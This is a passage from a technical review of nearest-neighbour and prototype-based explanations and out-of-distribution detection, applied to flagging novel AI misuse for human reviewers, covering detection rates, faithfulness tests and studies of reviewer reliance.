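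Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, use the distance to the k-th nearest training example, whatever its class, instead of the distance to a centroid. They set the cut-off to accept 95 per cent of known items, so they need no novel examples to choose it. They compare their method with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an item is from a class's centroid relative to the data's spread in each direction.

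With an encoder trained on ten classes of small photographs using the supervised contrastive loss, the neighbour test wrongly accepted 11.07 per cent of unfamiliar images and the Mahalanobis test 16.52 per cent. With an encoder trained as an ordinary classifier, they accepted 29.15 and 37.94 per cent. So the training made a bigger difference than the choice of distance. Unfamiliar images that resembled the known ones were much harder to reject. Even with the contrastive encoder, the neighbour test accepted 38.83 per cent of images from a closely related collection with 100 other classes.

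The neighbour test suits explanations based on counting neighbours, since the program has already found the ten nearest examples and only needs to report how far away the tenth is. *Diagnosing Generalization Boundaries in AI-Based Vulnerability Detection via Calibrated Embedding Distances* (2026) uses a similar score, the average distance to the nearest examples, because software vulnerabilities form many local groups. It also sorts test items into ten bands by distance and measures accuracy in each. A reviewer could directly use a figure such as "at this distance, the named class was right for 6 in 10 past items", as long as the past items included some novel ones.

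Transcend uses a score like the credibility score in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, but calculates it separately for each class, as the share of members that are at least as unusual as the new item. This share is easier to interpret than a score of 3.5, because a cut-off of 0.05 should reject about 5 per cent of genuine members if new cases resemble the old ones. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) builds on this method for malware. Alharbi and Syed use the same family of tests to show a warning beside a file's priority without changing the priority.

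*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores for detecting unfamiliar images and found that none was best in every setting. For conventional image networks, scores based on the classifier's raw outputs did best on unfamiliar images that resembled the training data, and scores based on the geometry of the latent space became more competitive as the images became more different. For fine-tuned transformers, a newer type of network, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly an item fits the main directions of the training data. An improved Mahalanobis distance rarely reached the top group on the smaller datasets but was most often the best score on ImageNet.

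Measurements of a network's latent space could predict a good shortlist of scores without any unfamiliar images, but only when moving between closely related networks. For fine-tuned transformers and ImageNet models, a random shortlist of the same length did about as well. The tests did not include encoders trained with the supervised contrastive loss, or any text, so a company would have to withhold some of its own misuse classes and see which score detects them.

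There are few results on text, and most concern the boundary between safe and harmful. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) describes a filter for language models with a rule much like CADE's. The filter measures the Mahalanobis distance from a prompt to the average safe prompt and to the average unsafe one, and marks the prompt as unfamiliar if the smaller distance exceeds a limit. *Trust The Typical* (2026) tested whether neighbour distance, Mahalanobis distance and a score from the classifier's outputs could detect harmful text when applied to text embeddings. Neighbour distance ranked toxic text reasonably well, but at a true-positive rate of 95 per cent, all three methods had false-positive rates above 80 per cent. Telling new misuse from known misuse is a different task, and an encoder trained on misuse classes might do better, but the photograph results may not carry over.

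A system can also avoid using known attack classes. *UNAD+* (Alzubi and Stahl, 2026) detects unknown network attacks with a group of models trained only on harmless traffic. It then trains a classifier on what those models found, and explains the classifier's decisions by showing which features of a connection mattered most. The analyst sees no nearest class that could mislead them, but has no past cases for comparison. The explanation describes only the classifier, not the models that detected the attack.

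### How many novel items still get a name

A rejection test always lets some novel items through, and the effect on reviewers depends on how many novel items arrive. Suppose reviewers receive 1,000 flagged items, of which 100 are novel. The test rejects 80 per cent of the novel items and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of the rest. It therefore withholds the class name for 80 novel and 45 known items, leaving 875 with a name. Of these, 20 are novel, so 2.3 per cent of the names are wrong because the items belong to no known class. Without the test, the figure would be 10 per cent.

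If 300 of the 1,000 items are novel, perhaps because a new scheme is spreading, the same test names a class for 725 items, 60 of which are novel. The novel share of the named items rises to 8.3 per cent, although the test is no worse.

An 80 per cent detection rate is also optimistic for new misuse that resembles the old. If the scores of known and novel items follow bell curves of equal width, catching 80 per cent of novel items while wrongly flagging 5 per cent of known ones requires an AUC of about 0.96. The best AUC in *Domain Feature Collapse* for new classes from the same kind of photographs was 0.78. Under the same assumption and at the same error rate, a test with that AUC would catch only 29 per cent of novel items.

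| Novel items in 1,000 | Novel items caught | Items named | Novel items among them | Share of names wrong in kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80% | 875 | 20 | 2.3% |
| 300 | 80% | 725 | 60 | 8.3% |
| 100 | 29% | 926 | 71 | 7.7% |
| 300 | 29% | 878 | 213 | 24.3% |

The last column leaves out known items that are given the name of the wrong known class. Nandakumar and colleagues found 93 per cent accuracy for known attacks. At that rate, about 60 of the 855 known items named in the first row would have the wrong name, three times the number of misnamed novel items. A rejection test does little to catch these errors.

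The 5 per cent rejection rate for known items is uncertain too. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, set the cut-offs of several jailbreak detectors so that each would wrongly flag 5 per cent of a curated set of harmless prompts. One of the detectors wrongly flagged between 12 and 27 per cent of harmless prompts from real users, depending on the language model it was monitoring. A rejection test calibrated on tidy, well-documented cases could go wrong in the same way. If it rejected 20 per cent of known items instead of 5, the share of misnamed novel items in the first row would hardly change, at 2.7 per cent. But the test would withhold 260 names instead of 125, and the share of those items that were novel would fall from 64 to 31 per cent. Reviewers would lose a useful name for 180 ordinary cases and might stop taking the warning seriously.

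That error would also distort estimates of how much new misuse there is. If the rates of 80 and 5 per cent are right, the number of novel items in 1,000 is (names withheld − 50) ÷ 0.75, so 125 withheld names correctly imply 100 novel items. With 260 withheld, the formula gives 280 novel items when there are still only 100. A team can check by having reviewers investigate a random sample of the named and withheld items without seeing the system's output.

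The novel items that pass the test are the ones that look most like typical members of a known class, as the freight-company account does when the encoder has lost the information about the account's purpose. The reviewer will have no list of differences for these items, because CADE produces one only for items it rejects.

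## Testing whether the neighbour is the real reason

When a novel item passes the rejection test, the reviewer sees only the name of a known class. That name can accurately explain one of the system's outputs but be unrelated to another, so a team has to check whether the neighbours helped produce each output it shows a reviewer.

### Which outputs the neighbours explain

Deloitte's system raises alarms based on reconstruction errors, not on the neighbours. Nandakumar and colleagues call classification in the latent space "a post-processing step", and removing it would not change any of the alarms.

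Two items can even have identical neighbours but different alarms. In the earlier example of accounts described by delivery and purpose, if the encoder keeps only delivery, the second half of the autoencoder has no information about purpose. It outputs 0 for purpose, the value every training example had.

| Account | Delivery, purpose | Latent position | Rebuilt as | Rebuilding error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
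| Ordinary phishing | 0.2, 0 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0 | 0 |
| Freight company | 0.2, 5 | 0.2 | 0.2, 0 | 5 |

Both accounts have the same position in the latent space, so they have the same neighbours and nearest class. Only the freight-company account raises an alarm. The cause is its purpose, which is missing from the latent space. The design works well here as a detector, since the rebuilding error catches an account that a distance test would accept. But the reviewer would read "credential phishing" beside the alarm, even though the account's purpose is the one thing that makes it unlike phishing.

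Nandakumar and colleagues say that the neighbours indicate why the model made its prediction. This is wrong if "prediction" means the alarm. If it means the class, the statement is true but adds little, because the class is simply the result of counting the neighbours' classes. Neighbours can give a threat hunter evidence that an alarm is false, but they are not the reason the model raised it.

A faithful explanation of the alarm is easy to produce. Redino and colleagues designed the detector to flag events with a high rebuilding error, and that error is an average of squared differences, one for each feature. A program can list the features the network rebuilt worst. For the freight-company account, the list would have one entry, purpose. (An encoder that reads text has no such named features, so there the list would need more work.)

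Other designs give different answers:

| Output | What produces it | Do the neighbours or distances explain it? |
|---|---|---|
| Deloitte's alarm | Rebuilding errors | No |
| A class chosen by neighbour vote | The count of neighbours | Yes |
| CADE's rejection | Distance to each centroid, relative to the class's spread | The distances do, but the nearest class may not be the one that set the score |
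| A jailbreak flag based on prototypes | Distances to the nearest harmful and benign prototypes | Yes |
| A label from a separate classifier | The classifier's own calculation | Not without further evidence |

### The nearest example may not count most

Even when similarity does produce the label, the example displayed can be the wrong one. *Bridging the Faithfulness Gap in Prototypical Models* (Koulogeorge, Xie and colleagues, 2025) examined language models that classify a text by comparing it with learned points called prototypes. These models multiply each similarity by a weight for the class and add the results. Two of the three systems examined chose which prototypes to show by similarity alone, ignoring the weights.

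Suppose a system of this kind labels the freight-company account as phishing on the strength of two prototypes:

| Prototype | Similarity | Weight for phishing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake bank page | 0.6 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Deadline notice to staff | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |

The display would show the deadline notice, which is nearer, although the bank page contributed almost three times as much to the label. If weights can be negative, a model can also choose a class mainly because the text counts against the other classes, in which case no similar example is the reason.

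The other fault is that the reviewer reads an example that was not used in the calculation. A learned prototype is a list of numbers with no text, so these systems show the nearest training example instead. Koulogeorge and colleagues measured the distance between prototype and example in two systems on two datasets, and it was above zero for every prototype. They count any gap as unfaithful, which seems too strict if the gap is tiny, but a reviewer can't tell how large it is.

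The repaired system ranks prototypes by weight times similarity and allows only positive weights. After training, it moves each prototype onto its nearest training example, so the displayed text belongs to a point the model actually uses.

Koulogeorge and colleagues describe the cost in accuracy as minor. For two of the three systems, average accuracy even rose by about 0.7 percentage points. For the third, ProtoTex, it fell by about 3 points, and that average hides some large losses. This is how ProtoTex did on a test of whether one text implies another, where guessing gets about 50 per cent:

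| Underlying language model | Accuracy before repair | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 66.7% | 53.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 60.0% | 52.7% |
| BART-large | 77.6% | 63.1% |
| ELECTRA | 73.2% | 72.2% |
| Llama-2-7b | 81.0% | 81.3% |

With BERT and RoBERTa, the repaired system was faithful but close to useless. A team would have to measure on its own data how much less useful the repair makes its system.

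A plain count of neighbours avoids both faults, because each stored case has one vote and the reviewer can read the cases that voted. Correcting for class size can remove this advantage. In the freight example, it gives each fake invoice five times the weight of a phishing case, and a display sorted by distance would not show this. Classifying by centroid and then showing a nearby case brings back the other fault, because the centroid determines the class.

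### Too few examples to fix the answer

Soria, Chihani and colleagues (2025), in *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks*, asked whether an explanation is enough to guarantee the prediction. They worked with ProtoPNet, an image classifier that compares parts of a photograph with prototypes and shows the most similar ones. In their hypothetical example, the strongest match in a photograph is a royal penguin's beak, with a similarity of 8, and the network predicts royal penguin by 115 points to 47. A second photograph has the same beak score but also matches two emperor penguin features, with scores of 6 and 7, and the network predicts emperor penguin by 137 to 115. The explanation in both cases is that the bird has a royal penguin's beak, so it does not guarantee the prediction.

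They then counted how many prototypes an explanation had to list to rule out every other class. The average was 25 for cars, 41 for a collection of small photographs and 239 for birds. Explanations usually show ten prototypes, and only handwritten digits needed fewer than that, so nearly all the standard explanations failed to rule out other classes. *Beyond L₂* (2026) has since adapted the method to other measures of similarity.

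The same check is simple for a neighbour vote. Six phishing cases out of ten guarantee the label, because the other four can't outvote them. But a display that shows only the three nearest cases shows too few to settle the vote, and the reviewer might see two fake invoices and one phishing case beside the label "credential phishing".

Wrong predictions needed much longer explanations. For cars, they averaged 141 prototypes, compared with 12 for correct predictions. Soria and colleagues suggest using length as a sign of uncertainty, citing earlier work that used it to detect out-of-distribution inputs. But the errors in their own tests were on known classes. A novel item deep inside the phishing cluster would have ten phishing neighbours and a very short explanation, so length would not signal uncertainty.

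### Close for a reason the reviewer can't see

Even when the displayed examples did produce the label, they can mislead a reviewer who is wrong about what they have in common with the flagged item. In *This Looks Like That… Does it?*, Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021) trained ProtoPNet on photographs of 200 bird species. Before training, they compressed the training photographs of 100 randomly chosen species to low JPEG quality, a change people can barely see.

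In a compressed test photograph, the network might find a strong match between the bird's head and a prototype of a similar head. When the researchers gave it the uncompressed version, the similarity dropped sharply. Accuracy fell too, so the network had been using traces of compression to help identify the species, even though the explanation showed only a bird's head. Hoffmann and colleagues note that this could easily happen when training data come from different sources.

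A company's misuse cases come from different sources. If one team exported all the phishing transcripts with a tool that strips line breaks, an encoder could learn to treat missing line breaks as a sign of phishing. The reviewer would see two conversations about passwords and assume that passwords were the link. Training on varied copies of each item reduces the problem, although it also reduced accuracy in Hoffmann and colleagues' tests. Hoffmann and colleagues and *Birds look like cars* (2025) both found that people can also manipulate such explanations deliberately.

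Hanawa, Yokoi and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations*, looked for minimum standards that any explanation by similar examples should meet. They compared 14 ways to measure similarity on images, text and tables of numbers, using three tests:

- Replace the trained network with one that has random weights. The ranking of training examples by similarity should change completely, or the explanation doesn't depend on the model.
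- Check that the most similar training example has the class the model predicted.
- Merge the original classes at random into two groups and train a model on the groups. The most similar example should still come from the same original class.

The researchers treat the first as a test of faithfulness and the others as tests of plausibility.

| Similarity measure | Depends on the trained model | Same class | Same original class after merging |
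|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | No | 0.615 | 0.644 |
| Distance in the last hidden layer | Yes | 0.880 | 0.631 |
| Cosine similarity across all hidden layers | Not on every dataset | 0.871 | 0.738 |
| Cosine similarity of gradients | Yes | 0.996 | 0.753 |

Distance in the last hidden layer is the measure most like explaining a case by its nearest known class. It depends on the model and usually finds the right class. But after classes were merged, it did no better than comparing raw inputs. If a company trains on a broad label such as "fraud", the nearest fraud case may therefore be a poor guide to the kind of fraud. The networks tested were ordinary classifiers, so an encoder trained with a triplet loss might do better or worse.

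The gradient measure compares how two examples would change the model's weights in training. Hanawa and colleagues recommend it, but it succeeds at picking examples from the same class partly because it uses the predicted label and favours examples that share it. For a novel item the predicted label is always wrong, so the measure would tend to find examples that make the wrong label look convincing.

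These scores also need to be compared with chance. *Sparse, Efficient and Explainable Data Attribution with DualXDA* (2024), which reuses the tests, gives the chance score as 1 divided by the number of classes if the classes are equally large. With unequal classes it can be much higher. In the freight example, where most stored cases are technical-support scams, a stored case picked at random would match a new item's class 68 per cent of the time if new items arrived in the same proportions.

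### When the detector and the classifier are separate

The neighbour can also come from a different network than the one that chose the label. CADE trains a separate autoencoder to monitor a malware classifier, and He and colleagues object that the autoencoder's distances don't reflect the patterns the classifier relies on. An explanation based on those distances describes the autoencoder and may have little to do with why the classifier chose a label or why that label is unreliable.

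DREAM, their alternative, links the two networks during training. It rebuilds each app from its latent numbers and runs both the original and the rebuilt app through the classifier. DREAM penalises any difference between the classifier's two outputs, which pushes the latent space to keep the information the classifier uses. Some of the latent numbers represent labelled behaviours, which the researchers call concepts. DREAM's explanations compare an app with the class the classifier predicted, instead of the class with the nearest centroid.

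*Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the DREAM paper, tested whether this matters. With the simplest of three classifiers, CADE detected unseen malware families about as well as DREAM, but with the more complex ones its performance fell by as much as 26.5 per cent. A separate detector may therefore be good enough for simple classifiers, but AI companies rarely use them.

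They also compared explanations by having each method choose features to replace in an unfamiliar app. They then measured how much of the distance to the reference example the replacement removed, and what share of the class's training apps were at least as unusual as the altered app. A typical member of the class would score about 50 per cent on the second measure.

| Method | Distance removed | Class members at least as unusual |
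|---|---|---|
| Random features | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| A gradient method | 35.5% | 22.8% |
| CADE | 97.4% | 17.3% |
| DREAM | 97.4% | 33.1% |

CADE moved the apps almost all the way to the reference in its own latent space, but they still looked very odd by the second measure. The gradient method removed much less of the distance but did better on the second measure, so a near-perfect result in one network's latent space is weak evidence about another network. However, the comparison favours DREAM, because the second measure uses DREAM's own novelty score, which its explanations are designed to lower. Much of the benefit seems to come from DREAM's concepts. When the researchers ran CADE's search on those concepts instead of raw features, it scored 35.1 per cent, against 39.1 for DREAM.

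The concepts may be unreliable for novel items. He and colleagues took ten behaviours from threat reports and assigned them to whole families, so every app in a family has the same behaviour labels. A network could learn to output "steals information" by recognising the families that do it. If so, an unfamiliar app that lands near one of those families would get the family's behaviours as well as its name. The researchers acknowledge that the explanations may be inaccurate for out-of-distribution samples, and they let analysts correct them. A company using this approach should label each account's behaviours separately.

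Some companies flag misuse with a large language model, which has no labelled neighbours to show. *Learning to Explain* (2025) trains a separate prototype model to imitate such a classifier, and judges it partly by how often it predicts the classifier's answer. Even if the two models usually agree, they may reach their answers in different ways. They are most likely to disagree on items unlike those used to compare them, and those are the items for which a reviewer most needs the explanation.

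### Six tests and their pass marks

No standard set of tests exists. *This looks like what?* (2025), a survey of prototype models for images, lists non-standardised evaluation among the field's open problems. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) shows that three criteria for faithfulness can rank the same explanations differently. A team that picks its test after seeing the results could probably find one that its explanations pass, so it should choose its tests and set the pass marks in advance. The pass marks below are reasonable starting points, not established thresholds.

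| Test | Pass mark | What a pass means for a novel item |
|---|---|---|
| Trace the computation | Everything given as a reason took part in calculating that output | The explanation matches the calculation, even if the class is wrong |
| Remove the named class and recompute | The output changes | The output depended on that class, whether or not the item resembles it |
| Change the features said to matter | They move the item more than random features do, and irrelevant edits change the name for under 5% of items | The encoder responds to these features, though it may ignore others |
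| Retrain with other seeds | At least 9 of 10 encoders give the same name | The name isn't down to luck, but all ten encoders may miss the same thing |
| Randomise the weights | Neighbour rankings correlate at less than 0.2 | The neighbours depend on training, though perhaps on the wrong features |
| Hold out whole classes | The name matches analysts' first choice for at least 4 of 9 classes | Names are often sensible for new classes similar to the ones held out |

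Tracing comes first because it takes little work and can make the other tests unnecessary. An engineer lists what the program used to calculate each output and compares the list with what the reviewer sees. If a shared payment card triggered the flag, a display that gives phishing as the reason has failed, and no further experiment can change that. The result also holds for novel items, since the program runs the same steps for every item.

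Removal tests usually come in pairs. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives an explanation 1 for comprehensiveness if removing the parts the explanation cites changes the prediction, and 1 for sufficiency if keeping only those parts leaves the prediction the same. When the explanation cites neighbours, the parts are stored cases. Without its six phishing neighbours, the freight-company account would no longer count as phishing, because only three more phishing cases are among its 30 nearest examples. An account in the middle of the phishing cluster would keep its label, because other phishing cases would replace the ones removed. Its explanation would score 0 for comprehensiveness even though phishing cases were the reason for the label, so it is better to remove the whole class.

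After a class is removed, a neighbour vote can't name it, so the label always passes this test. The flag and the distances are the informative results. If the flag stays, phishing was not the reason for it. If the next class is nearly as close as phishing was, the choice between them was close to arbitrary, and the reviewer should see both. In the two-feature example, phishing is 0.2 away and fake invoices are 3.8 away, so phishing is clearly the nearest class, even though the account isn't phishing.

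A team tests features by editing the flagged item and running it again. *Smaller is Better* (2025) warns that removing features can create inputs unlike anything in the training data, so it fills the gaps with estimated values. For conversations, it makes sense to rewrite a passage rather than delete it. Some edits, such as changing the file format or translating the text, should not affect the result, but the JPEG experiment shows why a team has to check them.

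*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) sets a stricter standard, that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict how the model will treat related inputs. Someone who reads "credential phishing" would expect a different result if the sign-in page had no password box. If removing the box doesn't change the label, the explanation has misled them about the model.

This is also the best way to find out what an encoder ignores. Suppose a tester rewrites the freight-company conversation so that the page steals passwords and no chatbot is involved. Purpose falls from 5 to 0, but the account stays at 0.2 and the label doesn't change, so the encoder evidently ignores purpose. But somebody has to think of changing the purpose, and with a new scheme nobody may know which feature is new.

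Retraining with other random seeds shows whether the name depends on chance. In the two-feature example without weight decay, the weight on purpose keeps its random starting value:

| Starting weight on purpose | Position of the freight-company account | Nearest class |
|---|---|---|
| −0.04 | 0 | Credential phishing |
| 0.1 | 0.7 | Credential phishing |
| 0.4 | 2.2 | Fake invoice |

All three encoders place every training example in the same position, so they score the same on ordinary accuracy tests. Disagreement between seeds is therefore a useful warning that an item may be novel. Agreement is less reassuring, because with weight decay none of the encoders would represent purpose, and all would match the item to phishing.

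*From Confusion to Clarity* (2025) measures consistency by the distance between prototypes from different training runs. For neighbour explanations, comparing the attack class names and the lists of stored cases is safer, because two encoders can arrange the items identically but with the whole latent space rotated. The rotation can put matching prototypes far apart without changing any item's neighbours.

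For the randomisation test, a team ranks the stored cases by distance from the same item twice, once with the trained encoder and once with its weights randomised. If the two rankings correlate strongly, the neighbours mostly reflect something in the raw input, such as conversation length. Many text encoders start from a general-purpose language model, so comparing the neighbours before and after training on misuse is also useful. If they hardly change, the misuse labels have contributed little to the explanation. Neither comparison requires the item's true class, so both work on novel items.

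Of these tests, only holding out a whole class checks whether the named class makes sense for a new kind of attack. The team has to retrain the encoder without the held-out class, because deleting only its stored cases would leave its influence in the encoder's weights. Analysts choose the remaining class most similar to the held-out one before they see any results.

If the team holds out each of nine classes in turn, a name picked at random from the other eight would match the analysts' choice one time in eight. Four or more matches out of nine would happen by chance only about 2 per cent of the time, and three or more about 9 per cent. The team should count classes, not items, because accounts running the same scheme are not independent tests. It should also check that the system does better than one that always gives the same popular answer.

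The encoder has not been trained on a held-out class, but the company's staff already know about the class and have decided which information to collect about it. If they collected only chats, holding out a class would not test for deception that happens outside the chats, as with the dating-app personas.

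## Measuring whether reviewers decide better

An explanation can pass all six of those tests and still lead reviewers to worse decisions. The only way to find out is to give it to people and score their decisions. No published study seems to have done this with AI misuse reports, so most of the evidence comes from laypeople judging photographs. Their task resembles a reviewer's because a system names a class and shows similar past examples, and the person decides whether the class is right.

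If showing neighbours makes people accept nearly all of the system's outputs, their accuracy rises on items the system got right and falls on items it got wrong, and the two effects can cancel out in an average score. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends scoring responses to right and wrong outputs separately.

### Neighbours make a label more convincing

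Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, recruited about 60 laypeople for each of six displays. Each person judged whether a classifier had named the right bird species in each of 30 photographs, drawn from a set with equal numbers of right and wrong labels. One group saw only the label and a confidence score. A second group also saw up to five of the nearest training photographs from the named species. The confidence score shown to this group was the share of the 20 nearest neighbours with that label, the same kind of figure as "6 of 10 neighbours". A third group used a system that compared parts of photographs and marked the five best-matching parts with boxes.

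| Display | Right labels accepted | Wrong labels rejected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label and confidence only | 89.9% | 41.2% | 65.5% |
| Nearest photographs | 96.3% | 33.2% | 64.8% |
| Photographs with matching parts marked | 86.0% | 53.5% | 69.7% |

Overall accuracy hardly differs between the first two rows, but people who saw the nearest photographs accepted more labels of both kinds. (The 96.3 follows from the share of all labels that this group rejected.) On photographs of everyday objects, the group that saw the nearest photographs did clearly worse than the group that didn't, at 75.8 per cent against 81.6. But each group judged a different classifier's labels, so some of these differences may come from the photographs being labelled rather than the display.

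A comparison within one system isolates the effect of the boxes more cleanly. When the researchers hid the boxes but kept the same kind of photographs, accuracy on birds fell from 69.7 to 65.7 per cent. In misuse reports, the equivalent of the boxes would be marks on the passages that made two conversations similar, such as a deadline or a link.

### How a name anchors a reviewer

*Show me the evidence* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting a system's output when it is wrong. A reviewer can over-rely by not checking at all, or by checking carefully but anchoring, which means letting an early suggestion pull their later judgement towards it. For example, the label "credential phishing" anchors a reviewer on stolen passwords and leaves less time to find out what the chatbot does.

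Seeing a wrong name can make people less accurate than seeing none. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (2024) reports an experiment in which 600 people labelled photographs from a list of 1,000 options. The researchers had blurred some of the photographs or covered them with artificial snow or frost to make them harder for the classifier to label. In one set of hard photographs, the classifier's first choice was always wrong. People who saw no prediction labelled 23.6 per cent of these correctly, while people who saw the classifier's first choice labelled 16.9 per cent correctly. In another set, where the first choice was right for one photograph in ten, the figures were 52.2 and 40.9 per cent.

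So the wrong name made people miss answers they would otherwise have found, although the uncertainty ranges for the first pair overlap slightly. Over the whole experiment, showing the first choice raised accuracy from 41 to 63 per cent, so a company that looked only at that average would have missed the harm from wrong names.

Adding an explanation can make people more likely to follow an AI's output, but the evidence is mixed. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people followed predictions more often when these came with a neutrally worded explanation. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that people treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence and don't weigh its content. In a puzzle task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, adding an explanation raised people's confidence but not their accuracy. In another task, people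 given explanations agreed most often with correct outputs and also recovered most often from wrong ones.

### Showing rival classes

The usual way to address the anchoring problem is to show more than one class. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this in *PCNN* with bird photographs and laypeople from their institution. One group of 33 people saw five examples of the species the classifier had named, while another group of 27 saw one example from each of the classifier's five most probable species. Each person judged 30 labels.

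| | Examples from the named species | One example from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Right labels accepted | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Wrong labels rejected | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

Rival species made people more suspicious of labels in general, but also helped them tell right labels from wrong ones. The first group accepted right labels 13 percentage points more often than wrong ones, and the second group 29 points more often.

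Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong. The researchers sampled right and wrong labels in equal numbers, but the classifier was wrong on about 11 per cent of its full test set. At that rate, participants who behaved the same way would be right 83 per cent of the time with examples from the named species and 76 per cent with examples from rivals. Showing rivals would be better only if more than 29 per cent of labels were wrong, or if accepting a wrong label did more than three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The second condition seems likely in misuse review, where doubting a correct name mostly wastes time but accepting a wrong one can let an operator continue.

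Longer lists follow the same pattern. In the experiment with damaged photographs, some participants saw a prediction set, a list long enough to include the right label about 95 per cent of the time on ordinary photographs. On the hard photographs, where the system's first choice was always wrong, people with these lists scored 45.1 per cent, compared with 16.9 per cent for people shown only the first choice. On easy damaged photographs, people with the lists did worse, scoring 79.5 per cent compared with 89.6 per cent. The lists for the hard photographs averaged 30 labels or more, far too many for a reviewer to compare with a conversation.

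These results are hard to apply to novel items because the lists in the studies usually included the right answer. The prediction sets for hard damaged photographs contained it nine times in ten, and a bird classifier in *PCNN* had the right species among its top ten for 98.6 per cent of photographs. For the freight-company account, "phishing 6, fake invoice 3, technical-support scam 1" contains only wrong answers. A reviewer might notice that none of them fits, or might pick the best of the three. A list for reviewers should at least end with "none of these".

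Evidence against a prediction can also come from how the system labelled similar cases. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 26 people, many of them engineers and researchers, to guess either whether somebody earned more than $50,000 or what profession a biography described. Along with the model's prediction, participants sometimes saw the two nearest training cases, each with its true label and the model's label. At other times they saw which features had mattered most to the prediction.

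| | Income | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| Person without AI | 61.1% | 60.0% |
| Model alone, on the same cases | 62.5% | 62.5% |
| Person with prediction and important features | 60.6% | 64.4% |
| Person with prediction and two neighbours | 71.1% | 71.2% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy when the model was right. When it was wrong, participants shown neighbours did about as well as they had without AI, while those shown important features did worse. Whether the model had classified the neighbours correctly seems to explain much of the difference. Among the cases the model got wrong, participants reached the right answer in 20 of 23 decisions when it had also been wrong about both neighbours, but in only 9 of 33 when it had been right about both. This analysis was exploratory, and the numbers are small.

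A company could easily add such a record, for example by showing how many of the ten neighbours the system had named correctly when they were test cases. This would help with items in regions of the latent space where the system confuses attack classes, but it would do harm with the freight-company account if the encoder had placed it among textbook phishing cases, because the system's record on those would be perfect.

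### Typical examples instead of the closest ones

The closest members of a wrong class are the most likely to fool people. Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, tried showing more typical members instead. They used handwritten digits in Kannada, an Indian script, and recruited 98 English speakers online. For each digit, they computed a typical image from the median of every pixel and found the regions that mattered most to the classifier. They then picked the three training images that best matched the typical image in those regions. Participants saw either these images or the three closest ones, and judged whether 36 labels were correct, half of which were wrong.

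| | Closest images | Typical images |
|---|---|---|
| Rating of wrong labels (1 = incorrect, 5 = correct) | 2.83 | 2.49 |
| Rating of right labels | 4.35 | 4.33 |
| Correct judgements | 65% | 70% |
| Seconds per item | 15.7 | 12.9 |

Typical images helped people catch errors without making them doubt correct labels, while the rival species shown in *PCNN* did not do both. The gain is small, and every group saw an explanation, so both displays could in principle be worse than no explanation. Ratings of helpfulness, trust and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so a company that asked its reviewers which display they preferred would probably have missed the improvement.

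For the freight-company account, a typical phishing case would have a password box and an operator who uses the stolen logins, and the contrast might prompt the reviewer to recheck the sign-in page. But typical cases are a less faithful explanation. Ford and Keane's ranking formula compares each candidate with the typical image and does not include the item being explained. If the label came from a vote among neighbours, showing only typical cases hides the neighbours that determined it. A reviewer could see both sets of cases under separate headings.

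Another approach is to change the latent space so that people see neighbouring examples as similar. In *Learning Human-Compatible Representations for Case-Based Decision Support*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023) collected 4,000 judgements about which of two butterfly or moth photographs looked more like a third. They trained an encoder on both the class labels and these judgements, using a triplet loss for the judgements. Then they showed people a photograph with the nearest example of each class, without the model's prediction, and asked which class the photograph belonged to. They repeated this with chest X-rays, where the choice was between pneumonia and normal.

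| Examples chosen by | Butterfly or moth | Pneumonia or normal |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder trained on labels only | 60.5% | 63.8% |
| Random choice within each class | 77.5% | 65.9% |
| Encoder trained on labels and human judgements | 95.3% | 79.1% |

The encoder trained only on labels classified about 97 per cent of the images correctly. Yet for butterflies and moths, people did worse with its nearest examples than with random ones. High accuracy on known classes is therefore no evidence that the neighbours will help a reviewer. Leaving out the prediction also keeps people from anchoring on it, and a company could do the same by showing reviewers the nearest case from each of three classes, without counts. But the study used only two classes, the right one was always on the screen, and the participants were laypeople, even for the X-rays.

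Liu and colleagues warn against using one latent space to make the decision and another, more human-looking one to choose the examples, which they call "persuasion rather than justification". They also tested a display designed to persuade, which paired the nearest example of the predicted class with the furthest example of the other class. With their encoder, people's accuracy rose to 97.8 per cent for butterflies and moths and 90.0 per cent for X-rays, because the model was nearly always right. When a model is wrong, this display pushes people towards its mistake.

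For misuse reports, laypeople would probably match conversations by their wording, while investigators who know how each case ended could match them by purpose. The investigators' judgements might teach the encoder a feature that the labels leave out.

### Specialists and unfamiliar items

None of the experiments with neighbours recruited people for their expertise in the task. Specialists could be harder to anchor because they have their own theories, or easier because they handle many cases quickly. Chen and colleagues cite research on child-welfare staff in which less experienced workers followed a risk score more closely, while senior ones did more of their own screening. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), people with experience of AI switched from a wrong answer to the system's right one slightly less often than others did (47.1 against 51.0 per cent).

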